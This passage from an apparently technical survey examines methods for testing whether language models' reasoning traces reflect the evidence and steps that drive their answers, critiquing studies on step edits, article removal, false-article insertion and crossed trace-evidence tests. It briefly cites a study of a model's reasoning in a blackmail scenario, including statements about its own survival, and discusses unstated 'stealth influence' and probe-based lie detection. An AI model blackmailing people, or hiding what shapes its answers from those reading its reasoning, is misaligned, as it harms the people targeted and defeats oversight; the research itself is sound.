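The most obvious improvement is to edit every mention of a fact. In the addition experiment, this raised the share of sums that followed the edit from 21.1% to 100%, so it can handle repetition well. Editing every mention is harder in ordinary prose, where a trace may imply Norway by mentioning Oslo or a price in kroner. The model may also restore the original fact if it continues writing after the edit.

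Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling repeatedly until the content stays out of the trace. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience. They then compare the model's final decisions with and without the content:

importance⁺⁺(S) = D_KL( decisions when the content of S never reappears ‖ decisions when S is present )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 if they are identical. In the blackmail scenario, a simpler measure based on replacing the sentence only once gave roughly equal importance to all types of sentence. When the sentence's content was removed permanently, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important, while statements about the model's own survival scored only about 0.001 to 0.003.

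This would be hard to apply to the pump. With document 2 in the prompt, almost every continuation would mention Norway again. The few that never did would be a poor guide to the model's normal behaviour, perhaps because it had misread the document.

Researchers can also change several steps together, which helps when one step can substitute for another. Choosing which steps to change is difficult because a trace of 20 steps has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets.

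One simple edit is to cut off the end of the reasoning. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on mathematics problems and found the shortest opening from which the model could give the right answer. On average, the models didn't need the last 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the typical trace needed only its first step. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as redundancy in the trace. But their definition requires at least one step, so it can't show whether the first step contained everything needed or the model could have solved the problem without any trace. A longer cut removes more of the reasoning but leaves the prompt unchanged.

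### The True Thinking Score

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more careful method, the True Thinking Score. It tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered. The second test is meant to catch steps that matter but have a backup elsewhere in the trace.

Let y\* be the model's answer after its full trace, C the steps before the one being tested, and s the step itself. C′ and s′ are altered versions. The question q stays the same throughout. The score is

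N = Pr(y\* | q, C, s) − Pr(y\* | q, C, s′)

S = Pr(y\* | q, C′, s) − Pr(y\* | q, C′, s′)

TTS(s) = ½ ( |N| + |S| )

N, or necessity, is how much confidence in the answer drops when the step is wrong but the earlier ones are right. S, or sufficiency, is how much a correct step raises that confidence when the earlier ones are wrong. To get each probability, the researchers cut the trace after the tested step and add the words "The final result is". They alter a step by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers, or delete the step if it has no numbers. Because of the absolute values, a step that lowers confidence in the answer also counts as used.

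In an invented example, a step repeats an earlier calculation. Altering that step might lower the model's confidence only from 0.99 to 0.98 if the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.70 to 0.20 if they are altered too. A necessity test alone would score the step 0.01, making it look useless, but its True Thinking Score is about 0.26.

Most real steps still score very low. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this definition, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. For a 7-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems, the mean score was around 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

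The scores seem to track how much each step matters to the model's accuracy. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. A smaller Nemotron model trained on traces shortened this way kept its accuracy at 88% on the same kind of problem. The paper reports that the training made this model's reasoning 66% shorter, but its own figures, 732 tokens before and 488 after, give a reduction of one third.

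A low score can still have other explanations. In one trigonometry trace, the alterations changed a 1 to a 4 and cos² x to cos⁴ x in a line that checked the result. The model's confidence barely changed, and Zhao and colleagues classify the check as decorative. But the model may instead have treated the altered line as an error and ignored it. Altering all the earlier steps as well makes the text even less natural.

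The larger limitation for grounding is that the evidence never changes. The model can read the original question and any accompanying documents in all four versions of the prompt. Suppose a researcher applies the score to the step about the plant's location, replacing "Norway" with "Sweden". Assume that both invented models are certain of "Norway" with the true step, that their average confidence after the edit matches their rates above, and that altering the earlier step makes no difference. Then G scores ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 and U scores ½(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9, so the more careful test ranks them in the same wrong order.

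### What step edits are good for

A researcher who uses step edits could fairly reply that they were meant to test whether the answer depends on the trace, not to measure grounding. They are still the right kind of test for that dependence, which matters in its own right because people who read traces to catch mistakes or bad intentions need to know whether the written steps affect what the model does.

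A positive result can be quite convincing, especially when the edit should lead to a particular new answer. If the pump answer changes from "Norway" to "Sweden", general confusion is an unlikely explanation, because a confused model could have named any country. The result is even more convincing if the model also had document 2, which contradicts the edit. The 88.2% in the experiment with invented names is therefore good evidence that the steps influenced the answers, even if the figure is somewhat too high.

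An evidence edit can't replace this test either, because the model may have taken the new answer directly from the document without using the trace. Finding out whether the trace affected the answer requires changing the trace while keeping the document the same.

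## Changing the evidence and running the model again

Unlike a step edit, an evidence edit can test whether the documents shaped the trace. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Run the model several times on the original prompt, and store the traces and answers.
2. Remove a fact from the evidence, replace it with another, or insert a new one.
3. Run the model again from the start, as many times as before.
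4. Check whether the new traces and answers differ from the original ones by more than the original ones differ from each other.

In the pump example, an experimenter could delete document 2, replace "Norway" with "Sweden" in it, or add a document 3 that reads "The Halden plant moved to Denmark." Replacement usually gives the clearest result because the experimenter can predict a particular new word.

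Models normally choose each token partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different traces and even different answers. Without comparing the original runs with one another, an experimenter could mistake this variation for an effect of the edit.

### Removing one news article at a time

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues used a framework from Gur-Arieh and colleagues to test an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts news events. Each prompt contains a question, some background and usually five news articles. The model writes a reasoning trace, a short answer such as the name of a court, and the probability that this answer is correct.

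For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and ran the model three times on each edited prompt. They also ran it three times on each original prompt as a control. This gave 1,303 pairs of a question and a removed article, with two measurements for each pair:

forecast change = | average probability with the article − average probability without it |

trace change = similarity among control traces − similarity between control traces and new traces

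Similarity here is the average of a word-overlap score and a character-sequence score. A positive trace change means that removing the article altered the text more than an ordinary rerun does.

The two measurements were weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.215. The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 pairs, and in 107 of those (23%) the trace change was zero or negative. Sarfati and colleagues call this stealth influence, meaning that the article affected the forecast but not the written reasoning.

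### Can three runs support the 23% figure?

This interpretation assumes that removing the article caused the forecast to move in those 107 pairs. With only three runs per prompt, much of the movement could be chance. If the stated probability varies between reruns with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of σ√(2/3), or about 0.82σ. If σ were 6.5 percentage points, chance alone would move the forecast by more than 5 points in about 35% of pairs, which is also the observed share (460 of 1,303).

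The real σ could be smaller. Sarfati and colleagues set out to check that forecast changes exceed ordinary variation between reruns, but give no figure for this. Some of the effects are probably real, since the model answers at least 86% of questions correctly when the articles mention the answer and only about 30% when they don't. But all the pairs for one question share the same three control runs, so one unusual control run can create several apparent effects.

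The trace measurement has a similar problem. If removing an article has no effect on the trace, the two similarities are equal on average, and the trace change is zero or negative about half the time. So if 47% of the 460 large forecast changes (about 216) were due to chance, about half of those could also show a zero or negative trace change, which would be enough to account for all 107 stealth cases.

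Word overlap can also understate or overstate how much the reasoning changed. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" reverses a conclusion but hardly affects the overlap. If a trace no longer quotes the removed article, the overlap can fall a lot even though the argument is the same. The true rate of silent influence could therefore be higher or lower than 23%.

The forecast measurement can miss effects too, because the probability refers to whatever answer the model gives. If removing an article changes the answer from one court to another, and the model is 60% confident in both, the forecast change is zero. This could happen fairly often, because in a separate test on the same kind of question, the most common answer accounted for only 30% to 66% of runs, depending on the temperature.

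So the 23% figure is weak evidence. A simple check would be to run the original prompts three more times, treat those runs as if an article were missing, and count the stealth cases. More runs would also help, since with 50 per prompt the standard error in the example above would fall from 5.3 percentage points to 1.3.

### When another document has the same fact

In the other 843 pairs, the forecast moved by 5 points or less, but the model may still have used the removed article. News articles about the same event often repeat each other. If another document also placed the Halden plant in Norway, deleting document 2 would probably change nothing, even if the model had used it for the location.

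*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in long documents with charts and tables. Benchmarks for such documents usually label one place as the source of each fact. For 19.5% of the test questions in one benchmark, the document contained a full copy of a required fact elsewhere, often in a sentence that restated a chart. The true share is probably higher, because human reviewers found some copies that the original annotation had missed.

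They then took questions that models had answered correctly and masked either the labelled source or every known copy.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the labelled source masked | Still correct with every known copy masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

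The differences are large despite the small samples. For 41% to 56% of these answers, masking only the labelled source would have wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact.

Yuan and colleagues point out that masking one passage tests only whether that passage is necessary. Masking every passage that states a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. If two passages state the same fact, no combination of masks can show which one the model used.

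Finding every copy is also difficult. Masking every passage that contains a key word or number reduced correct answers at least as much as masking the known copies. But it covered three times the area, so some of the effect could come from losing other information.

### When the model already knows the fact

With every known copy masked, the models still answered 20% to 53% of the questions correctly. The search may have missed some copies, and some answers may have been guesses, but a model can also answer from memory.

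Memory also affects a common shortcut called leave-one-out attribution. Instead of generating a new answer, researchers calculate how much less probable the original answer becomes without a given document:

sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X)

Here, Y is the original answer, X the question, C the full set of documents and cᵢ the one removed. A score near zero can mean that the model did not use the document, that another document contains the same fact, or that the model can produce the fact without the documents.

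*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a rule for separating documents from memory. It sets negative scores to zero and calculates each document's share of the total. With *k* documents, a share of at least 1/*k* counts as support from the document, and a smaller share counts as mainly memory. But if two documents state the same fact, both may score near zero, so the rule could attribute the fact to memory even if the model had read it in one of them. The largest share also can't be below the average, 1/*k*, so if removing at least one of the documents lowers the probability even slightly, at least one will count as support.

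Replacing a fact is a better test for memory than removing it, because the replacement makes the document and the model's memory lead to different answers. Abbas and colleagues used their replacement test to label claims as coming from memory or from the documents, then checked whether leave-one-out scores could distinguish the two. Across six models, the AUC was only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. This comparison assumes that the replacement test labels claims correctly, but the result is still a good reason not to infer from removal alone that a claim came from memory.

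### When the edit looks wrong to the model

A replacement that contradicts what the model learned in training can also lead it to question the source. In about a quarter of Abbas and colleagues' records for Qwen2.5-14B, the model gave both the false value from the passages and the value it had learned, and added that the source seemed wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. Current models are much more capable, so they may detect such edits more often.

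These answers are hard to classify. The scoring rule counts an answer as based on the documents if it asserts the false value, even if the model also objects to that value. Three people labelled 120 answers from this model without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority label differed from the automatic label in 20 cases. In 18 of those, the majority label was memory and the automatic label was documents. In 15 of those 18, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. Both the documents and memory had clearly influenced such answers, so labelling them as one or the other loses information.

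Incomplete edits cause a more basic problem. An early version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, so the original value sometimes remained in the prompt. These leftover values roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.

### Inserting a false article

An invented article avoids some of these difficulties, because no other document contains its claim and it wasn't in the model's training data. Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write one misleading article for each of 489 forecasting questions. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged whether each trace mentioned the article and whether the trace accepted, weighed or rejected it.

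| What the forecaster did | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Adopted the false evidence and mentioned it | 81.2% |
| Mentioned the false evidence but resisted it | 14.7% |
| Adopted the false evidence without mentioning it | 2.5% |
| Neither | 1.6% |

The forecaster seems to accept false evidence far too readily, but its traces usually mention the article the evidence came from. The 2.5% slightly understates how often traces omit the article, because a question counted as mentioning it if any of its three traces did. Among individual runs that adopted the false evidence, 3.8% didn't mention the article.

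Sarfati and colleagues note that this rate isn't directly comparable with the 23% from removing articles. The two rates have different denominators and count different things as silence. A trace can mention an inserted article, but a model that never saw a removed article can't mention its absence. A judge looked for references to the inserted article, while the removal test used text similarity. The results therefore don't show that the model is more open about false evidence than about real evidence.

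### A probe inside the forecaster

Sarfati and colleagues also looked for signs of the edits inside the model. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) whether the final answer was correct. They then compared changes in the probe's estimate with changes in the model's stated probability.

Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, the two sets of changes had a rank correlation of 0.565 and went in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 stealth cases, they did so 78.5% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a lie detector that can pick up influences missing from the trace.

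This is decent evidence that the activations contain information about the model's confidence, but weaker evidence of concealment. If the probe reads the same runs that produce the stated probabilities, a random rise in confidence would affect both the probe's output and the forecast, so the two would move together even when removing the article had no effect. The probe was also trained to predict correct answers, so it can't show which article influenced a forecast or whether the trace misrepresented that influence.

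The contrast with the trace's correlation of 0.215 is also weaker than it looks, because that figure covers only the removals, while 0.565 includes the false articles, most of which the model adopted. And a measure of confidence should follow stated confidence more closely than word overlap does.

In the stealth cases, the probe's estimate moved by 0.065 on average, compared with 0.088 in other cases with nearly the same forecast change. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. The difference could also mean that more of the stealth cases were chance movements.

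### Renaming a premise

*Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, July 2026) tested individual steps of GPT-4o's reasoning on 50 invented-word puzzles from PrOntoQA. The dataset includes a proof for each puzzle, showing which premises each step needs.

One problem contains the premises "Stella is a bonkus" and "bonkuses are bunkuses", from which the model concludes that Stella is a bunkus. Nakamura replaces a word with a new one throughout the premises and reruns the model. If "bunkus" becomes "zqbunkus", the conclusion should become "Stella is a zqbunkus". If it does, that counts as evidence that the step depends on the second premise. A program converts the conclusions to a standard form before comparing them, so minor differences in wording don't matter. A separate control rewords a premise without changing its meaning, for example from "All X are Y" to "Every X is a Y".

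The test found 150 of the 183 dependencies in the proofs and reported 39 false ones, for an F1 of 0.806. A self-consistency baseline, which runs the same problem five times and assumes that any stable step depends on every premise, scored 0.343. This baseline is weak because it never changes a premise. A simple comparison of the text before and after the edit scored 0.787, so most of the gain comes from changing a premise rather than from the more elaborate analysis.

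All 33 missed dependencies involved premises that introduce an individual, such as "Stella is a bonkus". If "bonkus" becomes "zqbonkus" everywhere, the premises still lead to "Stella is a bunkus", so the conclusion should stay the same even though it depends on the premise. Nakamura documents this limitation and also tries changing the word in only one premise, which breaks the chain of inference. This finds more dependencies, but it also affects later steps that don't use the premise directly. Filtering out these indirect effects raises F1 slightly, to 0.819.

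This blind spot makes one of the paper's headline results misleading. Nakamura labels 66% of the correctly solved problems "right answer, wrong reasoning" because at least one step didn't respond to a premise it needed. But every such case involves a premise that introduces an individual, and a perfect reasoner would get the same label. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the label applies to 49 of the 50 problems. The label is therefore little evidence of whether either model reasoned badly.

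Reruns need a baseline even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness. Nakamura attributes 36 of the 39 false alarms to ordinary variation in GPT-4o's output. If repeated runs eliminated all 36, precision would rise from 79% to 98%, and F1 from 0.81 to about 0.89. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no false alarms, so the amount of variation depends on the model.

The effect of a faulty edit can also look like a property of the model, as happened in an earlier version of the study. The program sometimes added its prefix more than once, so one premise contained "zqfumpus" and another "zqzqzqfumpus", and the premises no longer connected. Claude Sonnet 4's output noted this, which Nakamura initially described as the model's own strategy. With the error fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the renamed chain.

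This is good evidence that editing the facts can reveal what a step depends on in formal puzzles. It's less clear how well the method would work on ordinary documents, where steps rarely reduce to a standard form. Even in these puzzles, the program couldn't interpret 12% of the step-premise comparisons, and counting these and other unscored cases against the test lowers F1 to 0.703. The proofs show only what each step should logically depend on, which may differ from what the model used.

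### Comparing effects with explanations

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compare the information that affects a model's answer with the information its explanation mentions, instead of checking whether a trace changes. When they asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, it preferred the woman about 70% of the time, even after they swapped the applicants' genders. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills but never gender.

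An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, identifies the concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms, and rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. For a concept C, the effect is

effect(C) = average over edits of D_KL(answers after the edit ‖ answers before)

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. GPT-4o also counts how often the explanations imply that C influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mention rates across concepts, so 1 means that explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and 0 means no relation.

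For medical questions, Matton and colleagues used 30 descriptions of patients from licensing exams. They only removed information, because it's hard to tell whether a small change to a clinical value should matter.

| Model | Faithfulness score | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which are now old. But the scores suggest that the explanations were only a rough guide to what affected the answers. All three models scored 0.95 on five everyday questions with fairly clear answers, so the method doesn't seem to find unfaithfulness everywhere.

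One medical question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food and further treatment in hospital. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned the fact that most affected its answer.

| Information in the question | Effect on the answer | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
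| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The explanations may still be right that the vital signs mattered. The woman's collapse and the fluids she received on the way to hospital also suggest low blood pressure, so removing the measurements might change little even if the model had used them. Duplicate documents cause the same problem. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated in this way, and they suggest changing several concepts together.

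GPT-4o's results on this question are harder to interpret, because the three effects were only 0.02 to 0.04. Two sets of 50 answers to the same unchanged two-option question would have an average divergence of about 0.02 by chance. Matton and colleagues reduce this noise by pooling information across questions, but effects this small remain uncertain.

The auxiliary model can also make mistakes. In one social-bias question, it was supposed to change only the people's races but changed their genders as well. An experimenter who doesn't check such edits could attribute the effect to the wrong fact.

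The score measures whether an explanation mentions the right evidence, which isn't quite the same as grounding. A step about vital signs could come from the question and change whenever the vital signs there change, but have no effect on the answer. That step would be grounded, yet it would lower the faithfulness score.

### Treating the trace as a program

Most of these tests check whether something changes, but when a trace contains calculations, a tester can use them to predict what the new answer should be. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, October 2026) used this idea to test traces from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on GSM8K arithmetic problems.

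In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The correct income is $18, but the model wrote

16 × 3 = 48; 48 − 3 = 45; 45 − 4 = 41; 2 × 41 = 82

Every equation in the trace is true, but the plan is wrong. Hegde's program replaces each number from the question with a variable and each intermediate result with a reference to the step that produced it. It can then run the same procedure on new numbers. With 32 eggs instead of 16, the procedure gives 178, but the model answered 72 when asked the changed question. This mismatch refutes the trace under the test, meaning that the trace counts as a poor description of what the model does. The correct answer to the changed question is 50, so the model was wrong again, but in a different way.

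Each edit must follow several rules. The number being changed must occur only once in the question, and the trace must use it. The new number can't match another one in the question, and the problem must stay realistic, with no half eggs, for example. The prediction must also change. Under these rules, 937 of 1,319 questions (71%) could be tested.

Hegde ran the procedures from 1,500 traces on changed questions with known answers. Procedures from correct traces gave the right new answer in 77.9% of cases, compared with 7.2% for those from incorrect traces. This shows that correct traces usually contain a procedure that also works on other numbers. Hegde also concludes that correct traces usually show how the model reached its answer, but the comparison doesn't establish this because it doesn't include the model's behaviour on the changed questions.

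The test itself does involve that behaviour. Its results cover 847 traces with a readable answer.

| Result of the test | Correct traces (268) | Wrong traces (579) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's new answer matches the prediction | 146 (54.5%) | 95 (16.4%) |
| The model's new answer doesn't match | 122 (45.5%) | 484 (83.6%) |

A match raises the chance that a trace is correct from 31.6% to 60.6%. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that a trace is wrong, because nearly half of the correct traces fail the test. Hegde attributes this to the model's poor arithmetic, since it answers only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly. Even if the original trace contains the right procedure, the model may make a mistake on the new numbers.

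Hegde normally asks each changed question only once, so a mismatch may also come from ordinary variation between runs. Asking the original question again would show how often the model gives a different answer to the same question.

The test still finds errors that are hard to detect in the trace alone. Two thirds of the model's wrong traces contain no false equation. A classifier that checked each trace against itself and the question flagged 12% of traces with a wrong plan but correct arithmetic, a lower rate than the 18.3% for correct traces. Changing a number in the question refuted 78% of these wrong traces. The test fails when a model repeats its mistake on the changed question, because the wrong procedure then predicts the model's wrong answer.

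### A changed trace may not have produced the answer

Even if editing a document changes both the trace and the answer in nearly every run, the model may have drawn the new answer directly from the document, without relying on the trace. Hegde's test has the same limitation, because the model also writes a new trace when it answers the changed question. A match shows that the old trace could be used to predict the new answer, but not that either answer depended on its trace.

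Sarfati and colleagues had a larger version of their forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, answer test questions without writing any reasoning. On 67% of the questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave with reasoning. Its stated confidence with and without reasoning was also closely correlated (rank correlation 0.90), and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. If the evidence often settles the answer before the trace begins, changing an article could change both the answer and the trace even when the trace has little influence on the answer. Separating the evidence's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace requires keeping the trace fixed while the evidence changes.

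## Giving the model a trace and evidence that disagree

A crossed test keeps a stored trace fixed and changes the evidence shown with it. Suppose E₀ is the original evidence about the pump, in which the Halden plant is in Norway, and E₁ is an edited version in which the plant is in Sweden. The model writes trace r₀ from E₀ and trace r₁ from E₁. The experimenter then asks the model for an answer for each of the four pairings of evidence and trace.

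| | Trace r₀ (concludes "Norway") | Trace r₁ (concludes "Sweden") |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence E₀ (Norway) | Both support "Norway" | "Norway" if the model follows the evidence, "Sweden" if it follows the trace |
| Evidence E₁ (Sweden) | "Sweden" if the model follows the evidence, "Norway" if it follows the trace | Both support "Sweden" |

Editing the evidence and rerunning the model changes the trace along with the evidence, so it only compares the top-left cell with the bottom-right one. Deleting the trace doesn't separate the two either, because the remaining evidence supports the same answer as before. Only the two off-diagonal cells pair a trace with evidence for a different answer, so that the model's answer can't match both.

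The test needs both off-diagonal cells because the model may have learned in training where Halden is. That memory would make it more likely to follow the evidence in the top-right cell and the trace in the bottom-left one. Averaging the two cells partly cancels this effect.

The test also avoids some problems with step edits. The model wrote r₁ itself, so the text is natural and should already give the location as Sweden throughout.

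An earlier version appears in Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They paired an original problem with reasoning for an altered problem, and the reverse, and compared accuracies:

indirect effect = average of Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₀₁)

direct effect = average of Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₁₀)

The first subscript is the version of the problem and the second is the version of the reasoning. A fall in accuracy shows that the swapped part matters, but not where the new answer came from, since accuracy also falls if the mismatch disrupts the model. It's more informative to use versions with different known answers and count how often the model gives each answer.

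### Two ways of asking for the answer

Li and colleagues did this with questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A language model proposed a false answer of the same type as the true one, such as a different birthplace for Jimmy Fallon, and a program replaced the true answer with it throughout the supporting paragraphs. They kept a pair of versions only if the same language model could get the intended answer from each. This left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.

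Each tested model wrote a trace from both versions. Li and colleagues kept the pairs in which each trace stated its own version's answer and not the other one. They then asked for the final answer in two ways:

- In continuation, the prompt contains the question and the evidence, and the stored trace goes into the model's own thinking block. The block closes and the model writes a short answer.
- In a separate call, the model gets a new request with thinking switched off. The user's message contains the question, the trace and then the evidence.

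The table shows results for the three main models when the evidence is only the supporting paragraphs. The trace's contribution is accuracy with a matching trace minus accuracy with a placeholder instead, in percentage points. Evidence-following is the share of conflicts in which the model gives the answer from the current evidence.

| Dataset and model | Trace's contribution: continuation | Trace's contribution: separate call | Evidence-following: continuation | Evidence-following: separate call |
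|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-20B | 4.7 | 4.7 | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS-20B | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-OSS-20B followed the HotpotQA evidence more than three times as often in a separate call as under continuation, even though the traces and evidence were the same. Most of its other answers followed the stale trace, as happened in 69.4% of conflicts under continuation and 15.9% in a separate call.

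Memory affects how often the model follows the evidence, but it doesn't explain the difference between continuation and a separate call. Under continuation, GPT-OSS-20B followed the original evidence in 31.7% of HotpotQA conflicts and the edited evidence in 16.3%. In a separate call, the figures were 84.4% and 71.7%.

Larger models followed the evidence somewhat more often under continuation. On the HotpotQA pairs retained for all four sizes of Qwen3, the rate rose from 8.7% with 4 billion parameters to 21.4% with 32 billion. Qwen3-14B gained much more from a separate call.

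### Why deleting the trace misses this

On HotpotQA, deleting the trace lowers GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 4.7 points in both settings. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that the model depends on its trace equally in both.

For example, suppose one model copies the conclusion of its trace and another checks the trace against document 2. With r₀ and the original evidence, both answer "Norway". Without the trace, both have to combine the two documents themselves, and they may make the same number of mistakes. Both benefit from the trace, but only the first defers to it. With r₁ and the original evidence, the first answers "Sweden" and the second still answers "Norway".

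Easy questions could also make the trace's contribution look similar under continuation and in a separate call. GPT-OSS-20B answered about 92% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without a trace, so a trace could add at most about 8 points. But the pattern was the same on MuSiQue with irrelevant paragraphs added to the evidence, where accuracy without a trace was below 60%. The trace contributed 38.1 points under continuation and 36.5 in a separate call, while evidence-following was still 7.0% under continuation and 41.3% in a separate call.

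The contributions differ by up to 4.7 points, and some of these differences are larger than chance would explain. But their direction varies by model, while a separate call raises evidence-following every time.

Deleting the evidence can mislead similarly. When Li and colleagues removed all the evidence at the answer stage, using a separate call, DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed only 6.9% of its answers, presumably because the trace already contained what it needed. But when the trace and the evidence disagreed, the model followed the evidence in 58.4% of cases.

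### Overriding a stale conclusion

Most of a trace's value is in its last line. Removing that line lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B by 2.9 to 8.5 points. A summary of the relevant source sentences, about as long as the trace, did about as well as the trace on HotpotQA and slightly better on MuSiQue. So at the answer stage, these models seem to use the trace mainly as a short statement of the result, and in a stale trace that statement is wrong.

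Li and colleagues instructed Qwen3-14B to compare the trace with the evidence and follow the evidence if they disagreed. On HotpotQA, the model followed the evidence in 12.9% of conflicts with this instruction, slightly less often than the 14.1% without it. One possible reason is that the model had nowhere to make the comparison, since its thinking block was already closed and it wrote only about nine tokens after the stored trace.

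Qwen3-14B did much better when it reasoned again from the current evidence, with the old trace supplied but labeled as earlier notes that might be outdated or wrong. It followed the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts, close to the 90.2% accuracy of its original reasoning. The generated text increased from 77 to 145 tokens per answer. The warning may account for part of the gain, since the experiment didn't test new reasoning without it.

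The order of the prompt also matters. The separate call puts the evidence last. When Li and colleagues put the trace last instead, evidence-following on HotpotQA fell from 74.2% to 37.8% for Gemma4-E4B and from 60.1% to 28.8% for Qwen3-14B. Across HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the change closed 60% to 91% of the gap to continuation for these two models. For GPT-OSS-20B it closed only 13% of the gap on HotpotQA and 40% on MuSiQue, so the thinking block and its accompanying instruction must matter more for that model. Labelling the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning made all three models follow the evidence slightly more often, which suggests that they don't follow a trace just because they wrote it.

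Reordering the same text can halve how often a model follows the evidence, so it's hard to assign the model a single rate. A published rate isn't much use without the exact prompt layout.

Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, found a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which fill in tokens anywhere in a response instead of writing from left to right. The researchers supplied evidence after a model had written part of its reasoning, then erased either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning. On 150 multiple-choice questions from HotpotQA, three models averaged 55.6% accuracy when they rewrote only the answer and 96.7% when they rewrote both. Rewriting both without useful evidence gave 33.6%, so a second attempt wasn't enough by itself. When the evidence was false, models that rewrote both adopted the false answer 90.0% of the time.

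Liao and Li also moved reasoning between runs that had received opposite evidence. The moved reasoning shifted answers toward its own conclusion by 28.3 points more than the same tokens in shuffled order, so the content mattered, not just the words. But the effect may depend on the question format. When questions had no answer choices, rewriting the reasoning still helped two of the models a great deal but made almost no difference for the third, Dream.

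### What the conflicts leave out

The experiment by Li and colleagues is strong evidence about how models answer when a trace and the evidence conflict, but weaker evidence about grounding. They kept only pairs in which each trace stated the answer from its own evidence, so the evidence had almost certainly shaped the remaining traces. For GPT-OSS-20B, 533 of the 683 HotpotQA pairs passed. The crossed test therefore measures what the model does with traces that are probably already grounded.

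The filter also favours traces with an explicit conclusion. A trace that discusses both documents without naming a country might influence the answer much less. The answers were also short, typically four or five tokens, and a model writing a long report might detect the conflict partway through.

The conflicts come from edited facts, and automatic checks can miss clues to the original answer, such as a translation of a name. A model that is reading the evidence could then appear to follow the trace. Missed clues can't explain the results with the original evidence and a stale trace, which show the same large difference between continuation and a separate call. It's less clear how models would treat real updates, such as a corrected news report, which might state that an earlier version was wrong.

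### Swapping the image

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so its evidence can be a diagram or a chart. These models often write sentences such as "let me check the figure again" while reasoning. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such sentences lead to a real check. They built 800 pairs of similar images that require different answers to the same question. After a model had reasoned about the first image, they added a sentence about checking the image again, replaced it with the second one and let the model continue.

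Accuracy fell by 18 to 60 percentage points in all 15 models. In a second condition, a user asked the model to re-examine the image after the swap, with the old reasoning still in the conversation. The table shows accuracy for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The "thinking" versions, unlike the "instruct" versions, are trained for long reasoning.

| Model | No swap | Swap, then the model's own "let me check" | Swap, then a user's request to check |
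|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
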